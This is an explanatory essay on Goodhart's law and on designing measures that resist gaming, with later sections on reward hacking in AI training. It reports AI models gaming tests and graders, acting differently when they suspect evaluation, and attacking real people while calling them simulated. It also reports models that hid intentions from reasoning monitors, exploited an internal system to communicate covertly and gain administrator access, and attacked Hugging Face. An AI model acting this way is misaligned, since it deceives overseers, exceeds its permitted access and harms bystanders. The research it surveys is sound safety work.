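The 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those runs, since it may have considered the possibility of a test and carried on as it would have anyway. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use. If it does so almost everywhere, its suspicion doesn't separate tests from real work as Volkswagen's software did.

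But the figure makes good results less reassuring. In a thousand runs, only about 40 would be free of such thoughts, which is too few for a good comparison, and those runs may be unusual in other ways. To learn whether awareness matters, researchers have to change it deliberately and see whether the behaviour changes.

Their results so far differ. Hobbhahn said that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the awareness and less when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 7 percent of runs with the line, down from 34 percent without it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent.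 The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the large effect comes from a single task.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

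These findings may be compatible. The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. A model that only suspects a test may not know what the tester wants. If so, designers should worry more about how often a model correctly guesses a test's purpose than about how often it suspects a test.

Companies could publish more evidence on how awareness of a test affects a model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic used interpretability tools on Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

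A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes everything as a simulation in its reasoning. Testers can't be as confident about good behaviour, because it might depend on the model's belief that someone is watching.

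Training models not to mention tests could make matters worse, because they might still recognise tests without mentioning them. Hiding tests from a system during its training raises similar problems. Making the tests more realistic seems safer. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from June 2026, starts with real conversations that users had with an earlier model. The researchers remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation, and let the new model continue it. Since a real user wrote the opening, it contains fewer of the artificial details that could reveal a test.

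This is close to Europe's road test and has some of the same limits. Old conversations can't show what people will ask once a new model can do more. Long tasks in which the model uses other software are also harder to replay, because somebody has to simulate that software's replies, and a mistake could reveal the test. A developer can check a random sample of real use after release, but by then harm that the tests missed may already have reached users.

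## Relying less on a measure that can be gamed

In Campbell's Chicago example, people trusted the census more than the vote count because so little depended on the census. A designer can aim for the same effect by keeping a flawed measure but letting less depend on it. The designer can give the measure less weight in the decision, use it to set a level that is good enough, or use it only to find problems.

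People put less effort into gaming a measure when they have less to gain from it. But even a gamed measure usually contains some information, and a designer who relies on it less gives up part of that information.

### How much weight to give a gamed score

A designer who knows that hospital scores are partly luck can mark them down by a fixed factor. Gaming is harder to correct for, because the amount of gaming depends on the factor the designer chooses. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out what the factor should be.

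Suppose a college bases scholarship offers on a test score and wants each offer to match the applicant's true preparation, q. Applicants also differ in gaming ability, g, such as access to coaching in exam tricks. Both are measured from their averages, vary independently and have a variance of 1. The college offers β times the score. Coaching is worth more when the offer depends more on the score, so the score is q + βg.

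The offer is then β(q + βg), which misses the applicant's true preparation by (1 − β)q − β²g. The average squared error across all applicants is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from holding back, since a well-prepared applicant gets too little. The second is the error from gaming.

| Weight, β | How the college arrives at it | Error from holding back | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
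| 0 | Ignores the test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Relies on the test fully | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.68 | Fits the weight to gamed scores | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

In this example, relying fully on the test is no better than ignoring it. A statistician who studied the gamed scores would do much better. When applicants expect a weight of β, the best prediction of q is the score multiplied by 1/(1 + β²). This is the same kind of discount as in the hospital example, with gaming in place of luck. If a college began with full weight and refitted its formula every year, it would use weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle at 0.68. At that point, the weight applicants expect is also the one that best fits their scores.

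Frankel and Kartik proved that the college should set the weight lower still. A weight of 0.68 makes the best possible use of the scores the college has, so a slightly lower weight wastes almost no information. It also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more accurate. Lowering the weight to 0.59 improves the scores enough that the best use of them would cut the error from 0.32 to 0.26. Because 0.59 is below the best weight for those improved scores, the error is 0.29, only 0.03 higher.

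The lower weight gives some applicants less than they deserve. At a weight of 0.59, an applicant with average gaming ability who is 1 above average in preparation gets 0.59 instead of the 1 she deserves. But an applicant with average preparation and a gaming ability of 1 gets an offer that is too high by only 0.35, compared with 1 under full reliance.

The right weight also depends on how much gaming varies among applicants. If the standard deviation of gaming ability were 2 instead of 1, the best weight would fall to about 0.42. If every applicant gamed equally, the college wouldn't need to lower the weight, because it could subtract the same number of points from everyone and recover the true ranking.

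### A promise that is tempting to break

Once applicants have taken the test expecting a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74. The college could switch to it and cut that year's error from 0.29 to 0.26. But if the next year's applicants expect 0.74, they will game more, and the error will rise to 0.37. The college therefore gains from the lower weight only if it can commit to keeping it, for example by publishing the formula before the test.

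Competition makes it harder to rely less on a measure. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will misjudge borrowers whom its rivals judge correctly, and one small bank can't reduce gaming across the whole market. Frankel and Kartik expect a market with many banks or colleges to end up at the equivalent of 0.68. A government rule, or an agreement among the colleges, could improve on that.

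The argument for a lower weight also assumes that the designer wants to know only q. If the skill of preparing for a test helps students later in college, then gaming ability is partly what the college is looking for, and a higher weight may be better. The same is true if the college wants the test to make pupils study. (Baker's repair-shop owner weakens the bonus to protect the mechanic's effort, while the college lowers the weight to protect its information.)

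Commitment can help far more than in the example if the best gamers are also the worst performers. For example, online sellers who buy fake reviews may also sell shoddy goods. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which a designer who keeps refitting the formula does little better than one who ignores the data, while one who commits to a formula gets almost every decision right.

Goodhart and the economist Christopher Hennessy later studied how to adjust penalised regression for gaming. This machine-learning method shrinks the weights in a formula so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. Ordinarily, it shrinks them according to how well each measure predicted the goal before anyone had a reason to game it, so it may drop a measure that is hard to game and keep one that is easy to game. Frankel and Kartik point out that most of Goodhart and Hennessy's analysis concerns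 gaming that destroys no information once the designer allows for it, as when every applicant games equally.

### A phone app in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out the scoring formula and took $30,000 in a day.

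Companies usually respond to gaming by keeping the formula secret and refitting it when it starts to fail. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulated the refitting, with numbers chosen to show how badly it can go. The standard formula had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Refitting made the formula swing between a large weight on the most gameable behaviour and almost none, and the error stayed above 1,000 in every round reported. A formula that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of about 7.

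They then tested the idea on real people with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 volunteers used their phones and paid them through weekly challenges. Financial regulations kept the team from making loans, so the app tried to guess traits such as income and intelligence, which the volunteers had reported or shown in a survey when they joined.

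The experiment had three stages:

1. In the first weeks, payment didn't depend on behaviour, so the app recorded normal phone use.
2. The researchers then paid people at random to change one behaviour at a time, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each one. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours.
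3. Finally, they offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app judged to be, say, high earners. Chance decided whether the app used a standard formula or one that allowed for gaming, and whether the person could see the formula.

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The standard formula for income therefore added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust formula reduced the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.54 cents, but cut the weight on outgoing texts to 0.11 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

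The table gives the typical gap, across all traits, between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with correct information about them.

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. When people were shown the robust formula instead, its error was only 9.3 percent higher than that of the hidden standard formula. When both formulas were hidden, the difference between their errors was small enough to be due to chance. People told only to act like a high earner often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, by making fewer calls and sending more texts.

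Lower weights on gameable behaviour are therefore most useful to a designer who has to publish the formula or expects it to leak. If nobody games the formula, they make it slightly less accurate. On the first-stage data, the robust formula's expected error was $3.74, compared with $3.66 for the standard one.

Neither formula was accurate, though. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. For the income challenge alone, the robust formula's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. A lender with years of repayment records could start with a better formula, but its borrowers would also have more money at stake and more time to learn how to game it.

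A designer also has to know how easy each behaviour is to change, and few can pay hundreds of people to find out. Asking people to predict it may be cheaper. For an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues had 177 people, including researchers, Busara staff and online workers, predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predictions underestimated how hard gaming was, but the difficulty they implied for each behaviour had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty. That is good enough to show which measures should get less weight.

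### Setting a level that is good enough

A designer can also limit how far people have an incentive to raise their score on a measure, instead of changing the measure's weight. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means looking for a solution that meets a fixed standard instead of the best possible one. Manheim thinks that salespeople with a fixed target are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than those who gain from every extra sale.

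Whether setting a standard reduces the pressure to game a measure depends on how people already perform. If most meet the standard comfortably, most are free of that pressure. But if many are just below it, they are under the same pressure as a salesman who is one sale short of his target on the last day of the month.

People who have met a standard also have no reason to go further. Manheim's example is a system of tradable emissions credits, in which countries that beat their goals could pass the surplus to countries that missed theirs. The goals were too easy, so there were too many credits and they became worthless. He suggests a tax on emissions might have worked better, because a polluter saves money on every tonne it cuts, however many it has already cut.

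A limit can also turn into a target. Regulators cap the hours that airline crews may work, and airlines have to log them. According to the safety specialist Steven Shorrock, whom Manheim cites, airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Some crews may now be more tired than they were before their hours were counted. A designer who sets a maximum should therefore choose a number that would be safe if everybody reached it.

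### When harder selection stops helping

How high a standard should be depends on the errors in the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a score as the goal plus an error and distinguishes four outcomes for the goal as a designer accepts only higher and higher scores.

| Form of the law | The goal, as selection gets harder | A case that produces it |
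|---|---|---|
| None | Rises towards its maximum, and the score still ranks the top scorers | Goal occasionally huge, errors never so, the two independent |
| Benign | Rises towards its maximum, but the score hardly ranks the top scorers | Goal and error both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Errors occasionally huge, goal never so, the two independent |
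| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Errors occasionally huge, and largest where the goal is lowest |

In the benign case, raising the cutoff still selects better people. Suppose the goal and the error are independent, with variances of 2 and 1. For a high cutoff m, the people who pass have an average true quality of about two thirds of m, so doubling the cutoff roughly doubles their quality. But their scores are so close together that the differences are mostly error. A college in this position has good reason to set a high cutoff, but little reason to prefer the first-ranked applicant to the tenth.

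In the weak case, selecting more strictly by score eventually becomes useless, because the highest scores come from huge errors and the people with those scores are about as good as average.

The strong form of Goodhart's law requires the measure's error to be related to the goal. In a sales contest, for example, the people with the fewest real customers might invent the biggest orders. A higher winning total would then make it more likely that the winner sold nothing. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's mathematical example, once the cutoff is high, doubling it can reduce the average value of the goal to a quarter of what it was.

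Earlier work assumed that the error was independent of the goal and found that making huge errors rarer improved the outcome. If the error is linked to the goal, making them rarer can worsen it. When Majka and El-Mhamdi made huge errors rarer, doubling the cutoff reduced the average goal to an eighth, because the few huge errors that remained came from people with even less of what the designer wanted. When both quantities follow a bell curve, the outcome remains benign even if they are linked, though the numbers change.

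These results describe selection pushed to its limit. A bank that screens a million applications, or a computer that searches billions of designs, is much more likely to encounter an extreme error than a manager choosing the best of ten candidates. The score alone doesn't show how much of it is true quality and how much is error, but a designer can investigate a random sample of people just above the cutoff, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. If their true quality no longer rises when the cutoff does, raising it further gains nothing.

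### Picking at random from the best

Sometimes the designer can't check the results until it is too late. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule for this situation called the quantilizer. She had AI systems in mind, but the rule applies to any choice from a long list of options. (Stopping an AI system's training early also limits how hard it pushes on a measure.)

The designer starts with a trusted distribution, a source of options that are normally safe, such as the plans that experienced people would draw up. The quantilizer ranks these options by the measure and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

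Suppose a hospital has 1,000 staff rotas of the kind its managers usually write, and ranks them by how much money they would save. One rota has a flaw that the ranking doesn't reflect, perhaps too few nurses on the night shift, and would cause $1 million in harm. The expected harm from a rota picked at random is $1,000. But understaffing saves money, so the flawed rota may well rank first, and a hospital that always picks the top one would then suffer the full $1 million in harm.

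If the hospital picks at random from the best 100 rotas, q is 0.1. The chance of getting the flawed one is at most 1 in 100, and the expected hidden cost is at most $10,000. If it picks from the best 10, q is 0.01 and the expected hidden cost could reach $100,000.

The general rule holds because the quantilizer makes each option in the best fraction q exactly 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, and never picks any other option. No option's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected hidden cost can't either. This is true whatever the hidden costs are, as long as none is negative, so the designer doesn't need to know anything about the tail of the error.

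The hospital gives up little in return. If the rotas' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, picking from the best tenth gives an average score of 95, and picking from the best hundredth gives 99.5. Narrowing the choice to the best hundredth therefore adds only 4.5 points but raises the limit on hidden harm tenfold. A standard of "at least 90" sets no such limit, because it lets the hospital choose any rota that scores 90 or more, which could include one that no experienced manager would write.

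The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If managers' ordinary rotas already cause serious harm, ten times as much may be intolerable. The quantilizer also can't find a really good rota if no manager has ever thought of one. The guarantee applies to each choice separately, so a hospital that uses the rule every week takes the risk every week, and choices that are harmless on their own may do damage together.

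Gaming by other people can also undermine the distribution. A city might pick contractors at random from the cheapest tenth of bids. Even if earlier bids were trustworthy, firms that learn the rule have a reason to submit many low bids they don't intend to honour, and the city is then choosing from a different distribution. The quantilizer protects designers from their own search for a high score, but does much less against people who can change the options.

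### Measuring only to find problems

A designer can also keep a measure but stop tying rewards to it. Manheim thinks that in most cases a measure can be used for feedback instead of to determine pay. A company could use its year-end figures to find out who is doing well and who is struggling, and ask the first group to mentor the second. A measure used this way can be quite crude, just as a strange noise from a car engine is a very good reason to open the bonnet even though the driver can rarely tell from it what is wrong.

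Measures meant to identify problems tend to become targets later. The UK introduced a phonics check for children in their second year of school to find those at risk of falling behind in reading. It was designed and tested for that purpose, but officials soon used it to judge teachers and schools. This gave teachers a reason to hide the struggling children the check was meant to find.

The pressure can also come from outside. Psychiatrists' diagnostic criteria are meant to guide treatment, but American insurers use the diagnosis to decide what to pay for. In Manheim's example, an insurer might refuse to cover counselling for generalised anxiety disorder but cover it for panic disorder. A clinician whose patient can't afford care is then under great pressure to record panic disorder.

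A promise to use a measure only for diagnosis is as tempting to break as the college's promise to use a low weight, because figures are more accurate when nobody is rewarded for them, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants to hand out rewards. Amazon told employees that token counts wouldn't affect their reviews, but some didn't believe it. A promise is easier to believe if managers can't break it. For example, a ministry that wants to know how well children read could test a random sample of pupils without recording their schools, and leave each teacher's own results with the teacher.

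### Not measuring at all

Manheim recommends dropping a measure when it distorts the work more than it helps, or when good data would cost more than the improvement is worth. Rewarding people for a number can attract those who care more about the reward than the work, and can discourage those who would have done the work well anyway. He cites the historian Jerry Muller's point that not all problems can be solved, and even fewer can be solved with metrics.

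One of his targets is the h-index, which the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed in 2005. A researcher has an index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The index is easy to look up, so universities use it when deciding on permanent posts. But other researchers seldom cite datasets and software as often as their importance deserves, so the index discourages people from producing them.

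If a university drops the index, a committee has to read and judge the candidates' work. The committee can recognise a valuable dataset, but it can also prefer its friends or reward flattery. A candidate with no allies may be better off with a flawed index that everyone can verify. The university could keep the index as a check on the committee, which would have to explain why it had turned down someone with a strong record.

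The other danger is that people will neglect what isn't measured. Manheim agrees that this happens, but thinks neglect is better when the only available measure would make things worse. Whether it is better depends on what people would do without being measured. Many researchers would share their data without a reward because they want others to use it, but the factories in Gujarat had no such motive to cut their pollution.

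## Preventing gaming of rewards in AI training

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task many times, a program called a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a proxy for whether the model did the task. It is also a target, because training changes the model in whatever way raises the score. The pressure to raise it is far heavier than the pressure on a school or hospital to improve its measured results.

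Joiner's list also applies to a model under this pressure. A model asked to repair a faulty program improves the system if it fixes the fault. It distorts the system if it writes code that passes the tests but leaves the fault in place, and it falsifies the data if it alters the tests or the recorded score. The last two are forms of reward hacking.

A model can learn to game its reward without any intent to cheat. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 1 percent of its attempts at a hard task. The exploit always passes, while honest work passes 5 percent of the time. If the developer trains the model to imitate its passing attempts, the exploit will make up about 17 percent of attempts after one round, 80 percent after two and 99 percent after three. On an easier task, where honest work passes half the time, the exploit would make up only about 7 percent of attempts after three rounds.

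### How far to push a learned reward

No program can check whether an answer is helpful. Developers therefore ask people to judge answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. Its predictions take little compute, so they can serve as the score in training, but they are sometimes wrong.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, from 2022, analysed the simplest way to optimise such a score. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. To compare this with other methods, OpenAI measured how far each one moves the model's answers from what it would normally write. The measure is the KL divergence, in units called nats. Accepting only answers from the best tenth, for example, is a distance of 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 10. For best-of-n, OpenAI gave the distance as

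log n − (n − 1)/n

With 64 answers, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n can apply only a little pressure. Reinforcement learning can go further. On tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to each question to reach 10 nats.

Researchers used the formula widely until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it gives an upper bound, not the exact distance. Choosing the best of 64 answers therefore moves the model by at most 3.2 nats.

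It is expensive to find the point where quality starts to fall, because people have to judge so many answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) avoided this by letting a fixed "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human judges. Its ratings trained a second, imperfect reward model, and the researchers optimised against the second while watching the first. If d is the square root of the distance in nats, the gold score followed these curves:

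- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at the start, and β how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. Quality then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers, so a developer who uses best-of-n will run out of money long before losing all the benefit. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less steep.

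The same pattern still appears in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), which trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Partly because reward models can be gamed in this way, developers have moved towards rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. These rewards remain useful through much longer training, but a model can game tests too.

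### Stopping before the goal suffers

A developer who knew when further training would start to harm the true goal could stop just before then. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a rule for when to stop, using small artificial worlds such as a grid that a program crosses square by square. They knew the true reward in each world but trained the program on a different one. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure to maximize the other reward increased.

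"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains geometrically why raising a measured reward can at first raise the true reward and later lower it. The possible behaviours are like a room with flat walls, and the measured and true rewards are each a direction across it. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, walking in the measured direction also makes progress in the true direction, until a wall blocks the way. After that, the only way to raise the measured reward is to slide along the wall, which may lower the true reward. With each new wall, a step adds less measured reward and is more likely to lower the true reward.

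This suggests that a developer who is confident the measured and true arrows are at most 30 degrees apart should stop once a step brings less than half the measured reward that a step of the same size in the best direction would. At that point the path is more than 60 degrees from the measured arrow, so it might be more than 90 degrees from the true one. In general, the threshold fraction is the sine of the largest plausible angle between the two arrows.

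The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but lost an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops training as soon as any plausible version of the true reward would fall, even though most versions would still be rising. It fails if the developer underestimates the angle, and the result can then be as bad as with no rule.

Nobody can map the environment in which a large language model is trained. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using a sample of expert judgements to estimate the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. A cruder method is to track a separate measure not used in training, such as the outside benchmarks in the counselling study, and stop training when it starts to fall. This works only as long as the developer doesn't also use that measure to choose models.

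### Reward hacking in recent models

Unlike the grid programs, current language models can often tell what their designers want, but they game the score anyway. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, gave models software and research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, and in every run of one task from another set. After o3 had produced one plan to game the score, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

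METR then added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a later review by MIRI's Joseph Rogero (2026), gives the percentages.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

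With 20 runs each, differences of this size could easily be chance, so the 95 percent doesn't show that the first instruction backfired. But none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. (They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.)

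METR's rates are probably too low. In a check on an older model, METR searched the same runs in two ways. It found three cases of cheating by inspecting suspiciously high scores and four by asking another AI model to look for cheating, but only two of these cases were found both ways.

Later models have gamed tests in more elaborate ways. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair programs. The AI model that did the audit classified 63 percent of the successful repairs as the result of finding a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

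Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark of how readily models exploit test cases, found that they generally do, except for Claude models. Cursor found the same, except for GPT models, while a third benchmark found the opposite. Task difficulty may explain part of this disagreement. Rogero notes that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions, which would make sense if exploits spread fastest on tasks that models rarely pass honestly.

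Learning to hack its rewards can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this during training became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

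### Models that side with the grader

One possible reason for this spread is that a model learns to work out what the grader rewards and then do it, which is more general than learning a particular exploit. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about what its grader rewards and what its developer prefers. They took versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty.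 In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty while the leaders prefer finishing the task at any cost. Each copy was then given a task it could finish only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
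| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the other when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

Later versions might simply have been more responsive to any documents, so the researchers repeated the exercise with trivial matters of coding style and with other authorities, including users and an invented European law. Across 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and the law, the versions' choices differed comparatively little.

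Training a model to reward hack also increased its shift towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Reinforcement learning may not always produce models that follow the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, so the evidence is limited.

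An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to suggest that the variety of training tasks affects whether a model learns a general habit of gaming rewards or only tricks for particular tasks. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, but the habit of working out what the grader checks could be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts. In the toy model, this habit could win out even if it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough.

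Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

### Protecting the tests and adding graders

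The most basic defence is to keep the score and the tests where the model can't change them. Letting the model read them can be a problem too. In METR's evaluations, o3 hacked its reward more than 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as on a set where it couldn't. The tasks in the first set were also harder and used different software, so visibility may account for only part of the gap.

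Hiding or varying the tests stops a model from writing code for known cases, but it has the weaknesses of any secret measure. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. A secret test also can't show whether the model worked out the answer or found it, a problem the technical report for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls "solution leakage". Many program-repair tasks come from real software whose developers have already published the fix, and a model that finds the fix will pass any fair test.

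MiMo's developers responded by preparing the training environments, screening them for exploits and auditing runs throughout training. They also turned early cases of hacking into lessons in which the model reviews its reasoning, revises the faulty step and continues properly. They say the lessons improved the model's behaviour, but it is hard to know what each measure contributed because they were all used together.

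Using several graders should make gaming harder, because a trick that raises one grader's score may not raise the others. This fails if the graders make the same mistakes, since averaging their scores would not remove a shared weakness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one that gamed the score, and found severe failures in particular categories across the models. *HARVE* proposes editing the part of a reward model that turns its internal features into a score, so that features typical of gaming count for less. This improved resistance to gaming across the eight models without retraining, and worked better than the retraining methods in the same comparison.

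A model trained against a fixed set of graders also has time to find what they miss. Baldo and colleagues add graders during training. A language model regularly checks samples of answers from the model being trained for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It writes a penalty for each habit, and a judge applies the penalties to every answer. Without the penalties, such habits spread to most answers and even to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. Adding them allowed training to continue for longer and improved the final models' results on outside benchmarks.

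### Repairing the loophole or punishing the model

A developer who catches a model using an exploit can give that attempt a low score. In the earlier example, honest work passed 5 percent of the time. If an audit catches 90 percent of exploits, the other 10 percent still pass, twice the rate for honest work, so exploits keep spreading. The audit has to catch more than 95 percent to make exploits pass less often than honest work. If honest work passes half the time, catching a little over half of exploits is enough. Audits are therefore much more effective on tasks the model can often solve.

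An audit that catches every crude exploit but only half of the subtle ones removes the crude ones and leaves the subtle ones to spread. METR warns about this. Rogero cites OpenAI research on models that write out their reasoning before they act. Monitoring that reasoning helped to detect reward hacking, but when developers used the monitor's findings as part of the reward, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking.

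METR prefers to use the monitor only to find loopholes and then repair the scoring code. The model is never penalized for being caught, so training gives it no reason to hide what it is doing. This takes more work, and each repair closes only one loophole. When the Qwen developers blocked some commands that gave access to published solutions, the models tried others.

Fixing the loophole also leaves the model's habits in place. According to Rogero, OpenAI models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July 2026, then revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed soon after. OpenAI could have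 returned to a version of the models from before the exploit spread, but it would have lost two months of training.

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit the damage from exploits that nobody has found. During training, the developer tells the model that hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following instructions, and developers hope it won't learn to disregard instructions in general. Anthropic found that this prevented wider misbehaviour better than its other remedies, but nobody fully understands why it works, and later research found situations where the misbehaviour returned. The method also doesn't stop the hacking, so a developer who needs working code still has to repair the tests.

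### Limiting how far training changes the model

While early stopping limits the amount of training, *regularisation* limits how training can change the model, usually by penalising unwanted kinds of change. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a regularisation method called PPR on coding tasks with a deliberate flaw that let the model supply its own test. Without regularisation, the model gave a wrong solution and a test that passed it in 49.8 percent of responses. PPR suppressed this hacking and kept the improvement in accuracy, without changing the grader or needing to detect exploits.

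This is a better tradeoff than the early-stopping rule's, though the two results come from very different settings. PPR had to counter one known exploit, while the early-stopping rule's guarantee holds for every possible true reward within the chosen angle, and a guarantee that broad is bound to require a greater sacrifice.

Developers can also intervene after training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) identifies a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies reward hacking, and pushes the activity away from that pattern only when it is strong. Corrections derived from coding tasks also worked on tasks in ordinary language, without harming the model's abilities. But the grader is still as easy to game, so any further training will reward the same behaviour.

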